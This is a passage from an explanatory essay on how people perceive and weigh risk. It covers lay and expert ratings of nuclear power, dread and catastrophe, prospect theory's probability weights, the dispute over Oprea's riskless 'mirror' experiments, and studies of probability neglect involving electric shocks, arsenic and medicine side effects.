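The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The correlation with annual deaths was 0.92 for the experts' ratings and between 0.50 and 0.62 for those of three lay groups. The lay groups therefore judged risk poorly if "risk" means annual deaths.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reject that conclusion in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Lay people's estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the technical estimates, but their ratings of "risk" departed from their own death estimates because they also considered catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Lay people and experts may therefore have been answering different questions, which is another reason, besides Sjöberg's, not to treat the gap in their ratings as a measure of public error.

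Experts are also fallible when they have to go beyond their data. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found better evidence that dread is not a belief about the usual number of deaths. They reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, averaged across 175 people. The more deaths people expected from something in an average year, the riskier they rated it, but they did not dread it noticeably more. People dreaded things that seemed catastrophic or threatening to future generations. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that improving a technology's safety statistics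 may do little to reduce dread.

In a more recent experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, San Diego gave people accurate information about the risks and benefits of different power sources, but hid the names of the sources from some of them. *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* (Johnson, 2019) compares this to a blind taste test. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports that participants supported nuclear power more when they saw only the numbers. Those who saw the name had no reason to be mistaken about the expected deaths, unless they distrusted the figures. They might have been overreacting to the name, but they might also have known things about nuclear power that the figures left out, such as its waste or its connection with weapons.

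### Error or value

Those who see dread as a distortion have a strong argument from scarce resources. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) discusses Zeckhauser and Viscusi's charge that officials overreact to improbable but vivid dangers and neglect ordinary ones. If a government could prevent one expected death by spending $10 million on reactors, or ten by spending it on roads, and chose the reactors because voters dread them, nine more people would be expected to die. Sunstein likewise worries that people feeling strong emotion neglect probability and demand protection that does little good.

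Slovic and his colleagues reply that scientists have no special insight into what a society should value. They argue that defining risk as deaths per year is a political act, because whoever does so has decided that consent, fairness and catastrophe don't count. The legal scholar Dan Kahan also disputes Sunstein's view of emotion. He argues that people's fears express their judgements about what matters, so an official who dismisses a fear may also be dismissing a value. These replies show that dread can be reasonable, but not that every part of it is, so each part needs to be addressed separately.

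Control can make people safer, but they often overestimate how much. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that the great majority of people think they are better than average drivers, and many of them must be wrong. This mistake makes driving seem safer than it is, so correcting it would bring the fears of driving and flying closer together by making people more afraid of driving rather than less afraid of flying. Some people may also prefer risks they control, even at a higher chance of death, and that preference may be unwise without involving a false belief.

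Consent is more plausibly a value. A woman who would gladly lend a friend $50 can still object to a stranger stealing $5. Likewise, she can accept the risks of skiing but object to a smaller risk that a factory imposes on her without her consent. Whether consent explains what people dread is less clear. When Gregory and Mendelsohn accounted for the other characteristics, voluntariness had almost no effect on either dread or perceived risk. They suggested that it may stand in for fairness or the benefit a person gets from the activity.

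The threat to future generations had the largest effect on both ratings. It is easy to defend the principle that people who get no electricity from a reactor should not have to live with its waste. How strongly this principle counts against nuclear power depends on how likely the waste is to escape and how much harm it would do, and people can be wrong about both. Two people may therefore agree about fairness and still disagree about the reactor. Better evidence about storage could settle their dispute, but not a dispute with someone who thinks it is wrong to leave any waste behind.

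### Accidents as signals

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) report that the two million people around it received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray. They also report that American support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, a reaction that seems absurd if the accident is measured by deaths.

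Slovic and his colleagues thought people had treated the accident as a signal that engineers understood reactors less well than they claimed. To test this, they asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, which differed in how much they revealed about the hazard. A bus skidding on ice revealed nothing new, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new model of car suggested that every car of that model might have the same fault. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, and of how much effort should go into preventing a recurrence, rose with how informative the accident was and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

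In a second study, 78 students considered accidents that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities. They rated how far each accident would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. This rating correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. It also correlated 0.94 with the seriousness of the accident, which is so high that the students may hardly have distinguished the two questions.

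It can be rational to react strongly to an accident that kills no one. Suppose Mei is 90 per cent sure that the engineers of a new reactor are right to expect one serious accident in 10,000 years. She allows a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked something and the real rate is one in 100 years. Her estimate for the first year is about 1 in 900. If an accident happens that year, she should become 92 per cent sure that the engineers overlooked something, and her estimate for the next year should rise to about 1 in 110. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone died. She would learn almost nothing from a bus skidding on ice, because she already knows how often that happens.

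The signal therefore concerns probability rather than preferences, and people can misread it. Slovic and his colleagues noted that the Three Mile Island accident convinced some people that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as proof that the safety systems worked. Mei's conclusion also depends heavily on her initial estimate of 10 per cent. If she had started at 0.1 per cent, a single accident would have raised her estimate that the engineers had missed something to only about 9 per cent.

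### Deaths that come together

Some analysts have proposed counting *N* deaths in one accident as *N* raised to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, a hundred deaths in one accident would count as about 251 separate deaths. Someone could defend this weighting as a value, since a disaster that kills most of a village also destroys the families and institutions that would have helped the survivors. Slovic and his colleagues still rejected such formulas as a guide to policy, because the formulas can't account for the large effects of an accident like Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths.

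People's fear may not rise steadily with the number of possible deaths. In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero proposed that people are most sensitive to risks that could wipe out a typical social circle. Bodemer and colleagues report that fear in that study peaked for risks that killed around 100 people and did not increase for larger groups. If that is right, people might exaggerate the risk of a plane crash yet give no extra weight to a disaster that would kill a million.

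Bodemer and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that sudden mass deaths do more lasting damage to a population than the same number of deaths spread over time. They illustrate this with 40 people in four age groups of ten, where each young adult has one child per generation. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population falls to 35 and then, because their children are never born, to 30. If a disease kills one young adult in each of five generations, the population declines gradually and reaches 30 in the sixth. Summed over this period, the disaster causes a loss of 20 more "people-years" than the disease. More detailed simulations, including one based on the American population in 2010, gave similar results, with the greatest losses when children and young adults died.

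However, both populations end up the same size, so the disaster causes a greater loss only because it strikes at the start, while most of the deaths from disease come later. If the disaster struck in the third generation, the two losses would be equal, and if it struck in the fifth, the disease would cause the loss of 20 more people-years. In the larger simulations, the sudden deaths also came at the start of the period over which the others were spread. This effect of timing is a good reason to prefer later deaths to earlier ones, but it gives little reason to fear a disaster that may come at any time.

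McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, also criticize the use of people-years, because the result depends on the period counted. They argue that natural selection could have favoured dread for another reason. A gene spreads by multiplying from one generation to the next, so an event that kills many of its carriers together slows its spread more than the same average number of separate deaths. If a catastrophe kills a proportion *p* of the carriers, its death rate counts for −ln(1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as the same rate of independent deaths. The factor is about 1.5 when 60 per cent die, but only 1.005 when 1 per cent die.

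A small band of relatives might well have been right to be especially afraid of a storm that could kill most of them. A modern plane crash kills a negligible share of anyone's relatives, unless the whole family is travelling together. McNamara and colleagues therefore say that preferring driving to flying is not rational today, even if evolution explains the preference.

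## Choice experiments with small stated probabilities

Choices between gambles with stated odds can isolate Karim's kind of fear. Suppose a woman knows that a gamble carries a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, and she would rather lose $8 for certain than face it. The expected loss is $5, so she seems to overweight the chance, as Karim did.

### How a choice reveals a decision weight

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions and showed each of them 56 gambles, half for gains and half for losses. A computer displayed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven more closely spaced amounts then narrowed the range. The sure amount at which the student switched was the student's cash equivalent for the gamble. For a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, the median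 cash equivalent was a sure loss of $8.

Converting $8 to a decision weight takes one more step, because losing $100 may not feel 12.5 times as bad as losing $8. Tversky and Kahneman assumed that how bad a loss feels is proportional to its size raised to some power, which they estimated at 0.88. If the sure loss and the gamble are equally bad, then 8^0.88 = *w* × 100^0.88, where *w* is the decision weight. This gives *w* = (8/100)^0.88, or about 0.11, so the students treated a 5 per cent chance roughly as an 11 per cent chance.

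Tversky and Kahneman then fitted a curve to the answers for all the probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ (gamma) controls how far the curve bends. If γ is 1, every probability gets exactly its own weight. The median estimate was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With γ = 0.69 the formula gives these weights:

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
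|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

The weight is higher than the probability up to a little under 40 per cent, and lower above that. So the theory doesn't predict that people overreact to every possible disaster. Someone who thought a disaster had a 60 per cent chance of happening would give it too little weight.

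Tversky and Kahneman explained the shape by proposing that people judge a probability by its distance from two reference points, impossibility and certainty, and that a change matters more to them near either one. Raising a chance from zero to 10 per cent matters more to them than raising it from 30 to 40 per cent. This leads to what they called the fourfold pattern. People gamble on unlikely gains and avoid gambling on likely ones, but they pay to escape unlikely losses and gamble to escape likely ones. Of the 25 students in their study, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern.

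The students' choices varied more than the curve suggests. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in a later session, the correlation between a student's two answers averaged only 0.55. Three of the 25 usually preferred to gamble when the chance of loss was 10 per cent or less, so they showed no sign of overweighting such chances.

A rare outcome also has to be extreme to get the extra weight. In the 1992 theory, the formula applies to the probability of losing a given amount or more, and an outcome's weight is how much including it raises the formula's result. If a gamble's worst outcome has a 1 per cent chance, its weight is 4 per cent. If another outcome also has a 1 per cent chance but there is a 49 per cent chance of something worse, its weight is w(0.50) − w(0.49), or about 0.6 per cent. On this theory, people overweight a catastrophe because it is both unlikely and the worst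 possible outcome.

### Why the curve is unreliable at one in a million

The lowest probability in the experiment was 1 per cent, and Tversky and Kahneman described the formula as a reasonably good approximation only between 5 and 95 per cent. The figure of 72 in the first row of the table therefore comes from extrapolating the formula, and is not evidence that people exaggerate one-in-a-million disasters 72 times over. For very small probabilities the formula is almost the same as p^0.69, so each tenfold fall in the probability roughly doubles the ratio of weight to probability, without limit.

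The evidence is thin even at 1 per cent, where the students saw only two gambles with a chance of loss. The median student was willing to lose $3 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $200, and $14 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $400. By the same calculation as before, the first answer implies a weight of 2.5 per cent and the second 5.2 per cent. The curve gives a weight of 4 per cent, which lies between the two.

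Small differences in γ also matter much more when probabilities are very small. Using 0.61 instead of 0.69 raises the weight of a 1 per cent chance from 4.0 to 5.5 per cent, a difference that would be hard to detect with 25 people. At one in a million, the same change raises the ratio of weight to probability from 72 to about 220.

Kahneman and Tversky had already warned in 1979 that people either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events, because they have trouble comprehending extreme probabilities. The smallest probability in their own data was 1 in 1,000. In that problem, 83 per cent of respondents chose to lose 5 Israeli pounds for certain rather than take a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the expected loss was the same. If the badness of a loss grows with its size as in the 1992 study, these people gave the 1 in 1,000 chance at least 2.3 times its proper weight. Kahneman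 and Tversky suggested in the 1979 abstract that such overweighting may contribute to the appeal of both insurance and gambling, although decisions about real insurance are more varied.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currencies. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, though the effects were often weaker than in 1979. Twelve of the 13 contrasts that prospect theory predicts also replicated. The pattern is therefore not limited to a few students in the 1970s. But repeating the old problems doesn't test how people respond to much smaller probabilities, or show why they answer as they do.

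### Learning the odds from experience

Most people learn about everyday risks by driving, eating and crossing the road many times and noticing how often something goes wrong, rather than from a stated percentage. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues tested whether learning from experience changes how much weight people give to rare events.

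One group read the usual descriptions of the gambles. The other saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button, and people could press both buttons for free as often as they liked. When they felt ready, they chose which gamble to play for real.

In one problem, people could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Some 64 per cent of those who read the odds took the sure loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who learned them by sampling outcomes. In a similar problem with gains, 48 per cent of the readers and 20 per cent of the samplers preferred a 10 per cent chance of winning 32 points to a sure 3. People seemed to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they discovered them by sampling, a difference known as the description–experience gap.

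Much of the explanation is that people sampled so little, with a median of 15 presses across both buttons. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9^7) of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent. A person who never sees the loss of 32 points has no reason to think it is possible. People who see it once in seven presses see it more often than its true rate, but there are too few of them to reverse the overall pattern of choices.

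Someone who samples outcomes without seeing the rare event underestimates its probability, but may not underweight it. To show that experience also changes the weighting, researchers have to compare people whose samples match the true odds.

Dirk Wulff and colleagues' 2018 paper, *A meta-analytic review of two modes of learning and the description–experience gap*, combined over 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It found a robust gap between choices based on described probabilities and choices based on experience. Reliance on small samples was the largest cause, but the gap remained even when sampling error was close to zero. In choices between a safe option and a risky one, there were still signs that people weighted probabilities differently after experience than after description. The size of the gap also depended heavily on the kind of problem.

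These results make it hard to claim that people naturally overweight rare events in general. Few people have lived through a reactor accident or a severe pandemic, let alone enough of them to estimate a rate. Someone who relies on her own experience would usually conclude that a catastrophe won't happen, but if the same person reads that it has a 1 per cent chance, she may give it several times that weight.

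### The same pattern without any risk

Even the overweighting of stated probabilities may have little to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value two kinds of payment described in nearly the same words. Each was a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random. A "deterministic mirror" paid the total in all 100 boxes, divided by 100. In this example, the lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of $25, while its mirror pays $2.50 for certain.

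The mirror involves no probability to overweight or danger to fear, so nobody has a reason to value it at anything but $2.50, and any other answer loses money. In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, in random order, by choosing between each one and a list of sure amounts. Some payments were gains and others were losses.

They misvalued the mirrors much as they had the lotteries, paying too much for 10 boxes of $25 and too little for 90. Averaged over all the relevant tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed it more strongly in one kind of task also tended to show it more strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). A theory based on attitudes to risk would predict the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 per cent of people behaved that way.

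Oprea concluded that much of what researchers call probability weighting is a response to complexity, meaning the effort of combining many pieces into a single value. People avoid that effort by using a rough shortcut. Arithmetic didn't seem to be the main obstacle, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly, contradicted themselves or did badly on a test of careful thinking. It was weaker among students playing for five times as much money, whose choices showed it only 82 per cent as strongly in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

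Asking people to name a price instead of choosing from a list also changed valuations, by about four times as much as removing the risk did. A decision weight estimated with one method therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait.

### Confused participants

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) reanalysed the data and came to a very different conclusion, which Simonsohn summarised on the research blog Data Colada. Before the tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid. Three-quarters got at least one wrong. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

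Other answers also suggested confusion. In the whole sample, 21 per cent of people gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Even participants who made no errors on the questions were incoherent 12.4 per cent of the time, more often than participants in any of the earlier studies.

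Confusion could produce Oprea's result in two ways. People may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries and valued them accordingly. Or they may have answered carelessly, which would look like probability weighting even if nobody weighted probabilities. Suppose nine people in ten correctly value the mirror with 10 boxes of $25 at $2.50, and the tenth picks a random amount between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, which raises the group's average to $3.50, as if people treated 10 per cent as 14 per cent. With 90 boxes of $25, the same carelessness lowers the average from $22.50 to $21.50, as if people treated 90 per cent as 86 per cent, though the median stays correct in both cases.

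Oprea (2025) defended his findings in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, partly by arguing that the pattern in the mirrors remains after dropping everyone who made an error, if one looks at means instead of medians. The error-free group's average valuations still differed clearly from the correct ones in every task, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was as strong as before.

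Oprea also denied that the questions measured lasting confusion. He had written them to teach the rules, so participants could guess again until they were right, and they had no incentive to get the first answer right. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions. Only 10 per cent of participants consistently answered as if they had mistaken a mirror for a lottery.

Simonsohn and Oprea then disagreed about whether to use means or medians. In *"Complexity" 2*, Simonsohn (2025) showed that most of the medians for individual mirrors did not change when he resampled the data 150 times. Almost no participants gave values close to the means; for the mirror worth $2.50, only about 3 per cent of the error-free participants did. Oprea answered in *Reply to Data Colada* that the median hides the direction of the mistakes, which were about three times as likely to go in the direction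 of prospect theory as against it.

That lopsidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. On a scale from $0 to $25, nine-tenths of the possible answers lie above $2.50, so someone who answers at random will overvalue the mirror about nine times out of ten. When 25 of the boxes contain money, three-quarters of the scale lies above the correct value, so random answers alone could produce a ratio of three to one. Oprea largely accepts this, and counts noisy answers among the shortcuts he set out to study. His critics call the same behaviour measurement error, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

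The remaining disagreement is about earlier research. If the participants in this experiment were unusually confused, their mistakes are weak evidence about participants in other studies of prospect theory. The comparison of 21 per cent with 3 per cent favours the critics here, although Oprea points out that they drew the lower figure from a small selection of studies.

### Later experiments

Simple choices between two options are a better test because careless answers can't produce the same pattern. A person who picks at random between a sure $2.50 and a 10 per cent chance of $25 takes the gamble half the time, and does the same when the chance is 90 per cent. Carelessness therefore pulls every result towards an even split and doesn't create a difference between likely and unlikely gains.

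George Wu ran an experiment of this kind with lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. The result only partly supported prospect theory, which predicts that a majority will take the gamble with a 10 per cent chance, because only about half did. Ferdinand Vieider also used simple choices but reached the opposite conclusion. Oprea reports that Vieider's participants chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, and he adds in a later reply that few of them gave incoherent answers.

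The two experiments disagree, so they can't settle whether the pattern reliably appears without risk. But confusing instructions are unlikely to fully explain either result. Wu found a difference between likely and unlikely gains that random answers could not have produced, and Vieider found similar behaviour in mirrors among people who seem to have been paying attention.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that riskless payments can produce the pattern but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception, such as that people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to, and they expected similar distortions where there was no risk. They also wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences",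 so they never presented decision weights as rational.

On this view, complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do, and is not an alternative to probability weighting. Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever a person chooses, wisely or not, whereas Oprea uses it only for what would serve the person's interests. Much of the conflict goes away if we keep the two meanings apart, because people's choices can follow the weighting curve even if it doesn't describe what they want.

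### Taste, mistake or noise

The cause of overweighting matters for deciding whether someone like Karim fears a disaster too much. If overweighting is a taste, he would stand by his choice after thinking it over, and an official might have some reason to respect it, as with Elsa's aversion to mass deaths. These experiments give little support to the idea that it is a taste, since the pattern weakens with higher stakes and more capable participants. Oprea also cites two studies in which people endorsed the rules of expected utility theory but broke them in their choices.

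If it is a mistake, Karim would want help correcting it, and a policy based on the actual probability would serve him better than one based on his reaction. The mistake may be hard to correct. Oprea notes that telling people a lottery's expected value has had little effect on how they value it. Wakker describes an alternative in which researchers use people's choices to estimate the distortion, remove it and treat what is left as a guide to what those people want.

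If it is noise, there may be no one like Karim, because most people could be giving a small probability its proper weight while a few careless answers raise the average. Noise can't explain everything, since the median participant in the error-free group still overvalued unlikely gains, and so did most of the students in 1992. But it becomes a much bigger problem as probabilities shrink. If 99 people in 100 correctly value a one-in-a-million chance of losing $25 at practically nothing, and one picks an amount at random between $0 and $25, the average comes to about 12 cents, some 5,000 times the expected loss.

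## Experiments on ignoring probability when outcomes are frightening

Most of the gambles in the last section were for modest sums of money, which few people dread losing. Sunstein argued in 2002 that strong emotions such as fear make people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They can do this without overestimating the danger. A man who neglects probability may agree that his flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing and still refuse to board, and he would refuse just as firmly if the chance were one in ten million.

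Sunstein wrote that large differences in probability often do affect people, but much less than standard theory predicts once their emotions are engaged. He also expected people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by neglecting it. As an example, he cited an unpublished study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster.

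Experiments have to distinguish complete neglect of probability from reduced sensitivity to it. A person who neglects probability completely would pay the same to escape a 1 per cent chance of harm as to escape a 99 per cent chance. Someone with reduced sensitivity would pay more to escape the 99 per cent chance, but far less than 99 times as much. Evidence that a danger is a hundred times smaller than people thought would somewhat reassure those with reduced sensitivity, but would not reassure those who neglect probability completely.

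To blame fear for probability neglect, researchers have to show that people respond less to the probability of a frightening outcome than to the same probability of a dull one. Finding that people pay about the same whatever the probability is not enough. Sunstein describes surveys in which people hardly responded to probability although nobody had tried to arouse their emotions. In one of them, people would pay only 20 per cent more to reduce their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

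### Electric shocks and lost cash

Rottenstreich and Hsee made that comparison in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some participants to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other participants faced the same chances of a $20 penalty. The table compares the median payments, as Sunstein and Zeckhauser report them, with the expected loss and the payments that Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas predict for a $20 loss.

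| | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on $20 | $0.20 | $19.80 | 99 |
| Prospect theory's prediction for $20 | $0.51 | $18.76 | 37 |
| Median payment to avoid losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Median payment to avoid a shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

People paid roughly what prospect theory predicts when cash was at stake, but they paid only 1.4 times as much to avoid an almost certain shock as to avoid a very unlikely one.

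But participants did not ignore probability completely. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) gives the median payment to avoid a certain shock as $19.86, almost twice the figure for a 99 per cent chance. So people would pay $7 to avoid the first percentage point of risk, $3 more for the next 98 together, and nearly $10 more for the last. Someone who ignored probability completely would have paid the same to avoid a certain shock as to avoid a 99 per cent chance of one.

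Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted this pattern. They proposed that when an outcome is affect-rich, meaning that it arouses strong feeling, people give extra weight to departures from impossibility and certainty and are less sensitive to changes in between. On this theory people still weigh probabilities, but the curve that describes their weighting bends more sharply than it does for money. The theory also predicts that people will worry too little about likely harms. People who faced a 99 per cent chance of a shock offered to pay only half as much to avoid it as others offered to avoid a certain shock.

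Rottenstreich and Hsee tested the same idea on pleasant outcomes by asking people to choose between a kiss from a film star and a sum of cash. People preferred the cash when the prize was certain and the kiss when it was unlikely, as if a small chance of a kiss counted for more than the same chance of money. Klein and colleagues repeated this choice in Many Labs 2 (2018), a large international replication project, and did not find the reversal. The difference between the groups was tiny and went against the prediction (d = −0.08, measured in standard deviations).

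Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock experiment. Its result weakens the theory that both experiments were meant to support, but it is not evidence of how much people would pay to avoid a shock.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran an experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water, and offered seven answers from $0 to "$800 or more". Some students read about a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others about a risk of 1 in 100,000. Half of the students also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later asked 67 students at Harvard the same questions.

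| Risk eliminated | Description | Chicago, mean (median) | Harvard, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Plain | $71 ($25) | $59 ($25) |
| 1 in 100,000 | Plain | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Vivid | $133 ($100) | $212 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000 | Vivid | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk multiplied the average payment by 2.7 with the plain description and by 1.8 with the vivid one. Students who read the vivid description therefore did respond to probability, though weakly. Sunstein acknowledged that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, at $123 in the plain groups and $108 in the vivid groups.

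The Harvard results fit the thesis better. The average payment rose fourfold with the plain description but only 18 per cent with the vivid one, and the median for the vivid one fell. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that the contrast between the descriptions was highly significant. But only 13 students read one vivid version and 15 read the other, too few to rule out a substantial rise in a larger group.

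In both places, students who read the plain description were also far from consistent. Someone who valued safety consistently would pay about ten times as much to eliminate ten times the risk, but these students paid about three or four times as much. The word "cancer" may have frightened them even without the gory details, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest. Or they may have had no feel for such small numbers, since each student saw only one.

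Zeckhauser and Sunstein also cite an experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared two real hazards. People responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, but they did distinguish between risks from radon, which seeps into basements. Sandman and colleagues calculated that the outrage people felt about nuclear waste had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that people may instead want compensation for the outrage itself. A homeowner might object mainly to a company dumping waste near her house, rather than to the risk of cancer, so the compensation she demanded would hardly vary with that risk.

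### The price of accepting a shock

In the Harvard shock experiment, 70 law students stated the lowest payment they would accept for a painful but harmless shock, or for a 1 per cent chance of one. If the experimenters' price was higher than a student's demand, the student would get the experimenters' price. Students had no reason to exaggerate, since a higher demand could not raise the payment but could lose them the deal.

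For a shock on the same day, the students' median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 per cent chance. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 if the shock was certain and $50 if it had a 1 per cent chance. In the published version of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) wrote that the price "did not vary" with probability, which is true of the median for a shock on the same day. The average demands for a certain shock were about twice those for a 1 per cent chance, but a few very large answers inflated the averages. None of these differences was statistically significant in groups of 12 to 23 students.

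This experiment came closer than the others to showing complete neglect of probability, but it had no comparison with money. Students who demanded $50 for a 1 per cent chance of a shock might also have named a round figure for a 1 per cent chance of a dull inconvenience. The experiment therefore shows strong insensitivity to probability, but not that fear caused it.

### Medicines and matched losses of money

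Comparing a shock with losing $20 is awkward because one participant may think the shock much worse, while another thinks it trivial. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz avoided this problem by letting each participant set their own prices for the outcomes.

Forty students in Basel first imagined an illness that two drugs treated equally well. One drug always caused a particular side effect, such as insomnia, and the other caused none. For each of 12 side effects, the students said how much extra they would pay for the drug without it. They then made 13 choices between drugs that might cause different side effects, and 13 matching choices between possible losses of money.

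Suppose Lena would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She must choose between drug A, which has a 15 per cent chance of causing fever, and drug B, which has a 10 per cent chance of causing insomnia. In a matching choice about money, she faces either a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs or a 10 per cent chance of losing 25. Given how she values the side effects, the expected losses in both choices are 3 francs for the first option and 2.50 francs for the second. If she takes the 10 per cent chance of losing money but chooses drug A, she seems to weigh probability when money is at stake but only severity when her health is.

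This difference is called the affect gap. Students chose the option with the better expected value 61 per cent of the time for money and 49 per cent of the time for medicines. They reversed their preference between a medical choice and its matching money choice in 46 per cent of cases.

Random answers would also produce many reversals, so Pachur and colleagues tested which of two rules best predicted each person's choices. A person who follows the expected-value rule multiplies each price by its probability. A person who follows the minimax rule picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad and disregards probability. The researchers used the same method in a later study of 96 students, and two other teams adapted it:

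| | People | Medicines: ignored probability | Medicines: weighed it | Medicines: neither rule fitted | Money: weighed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, first study | 40 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 60% |
| Pachur and colleagues, later study | 96 | 76% | 20% | 4% | 73% |
| Suter and colleagues, no prices shown | 42 | 31% | 29% | 40% | 95% |
| Suter and colleagues, prices shown | 40 | 22.5% | 32.5% | 45% | 92.5% |
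| Philips and colleagues | 153 | 61% | 36% | 3% | 85% |

The last row comes from *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, in which Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested Belgian students on 30 medical choices and 30 matching money choices. Their rule for ignoring probability was slightly different. It predicted that people would choose the drug whose side effect they had rated less upsetting, however likely that side effect was.

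The gap also appears with pleasant outcomes. Pachur and colleagues had 80 students choose between chances of winning hotel extras such as a sauna or a sea view. A rule that ignored probability best described the choices of 39 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent when the prizes were matching sums of money. Most students still weighed the probabilities of the hotel extras, so the shift was smaller than in the later study of medicines.

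### How literally people ignore the odds

The percentages in the table depend on which decision rules the researchers compared. Someone who responds weakly to probability fits neither the expected-value rule nor minimax, but the method classifies her under whichever is closer. Suppose Omar would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 40 to avoid insomnia, and he treats a 60 per cent chance as 50 per cent and a 20 per cent chance as 30 per cent. Given a choice between a 60 per cent chance of fever and a 20 per cent chance of insomnia, he chooses the fever, because 50 per cent of 20 is less than 30 per cent of 40. By the true probabilities, insomnia has the lower expected loss, so he appears to have ignored probability even though he took it into account.

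Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, addressed this by replacing the expected-value rule with prospect theory, which allows for distorted probability weights like Omar's. They gave 82 students 44 medical choices and 44 matching money choices, designed so that prospect theory and minimax would usually predict different answers. Among students who saw no prices, minimax was the best fit to the medical choices of only 31 per cent, and for 40 per cent neither theory did better than a coin toss. Prospect theory fitted the money choices of 95 per cent of the same students.

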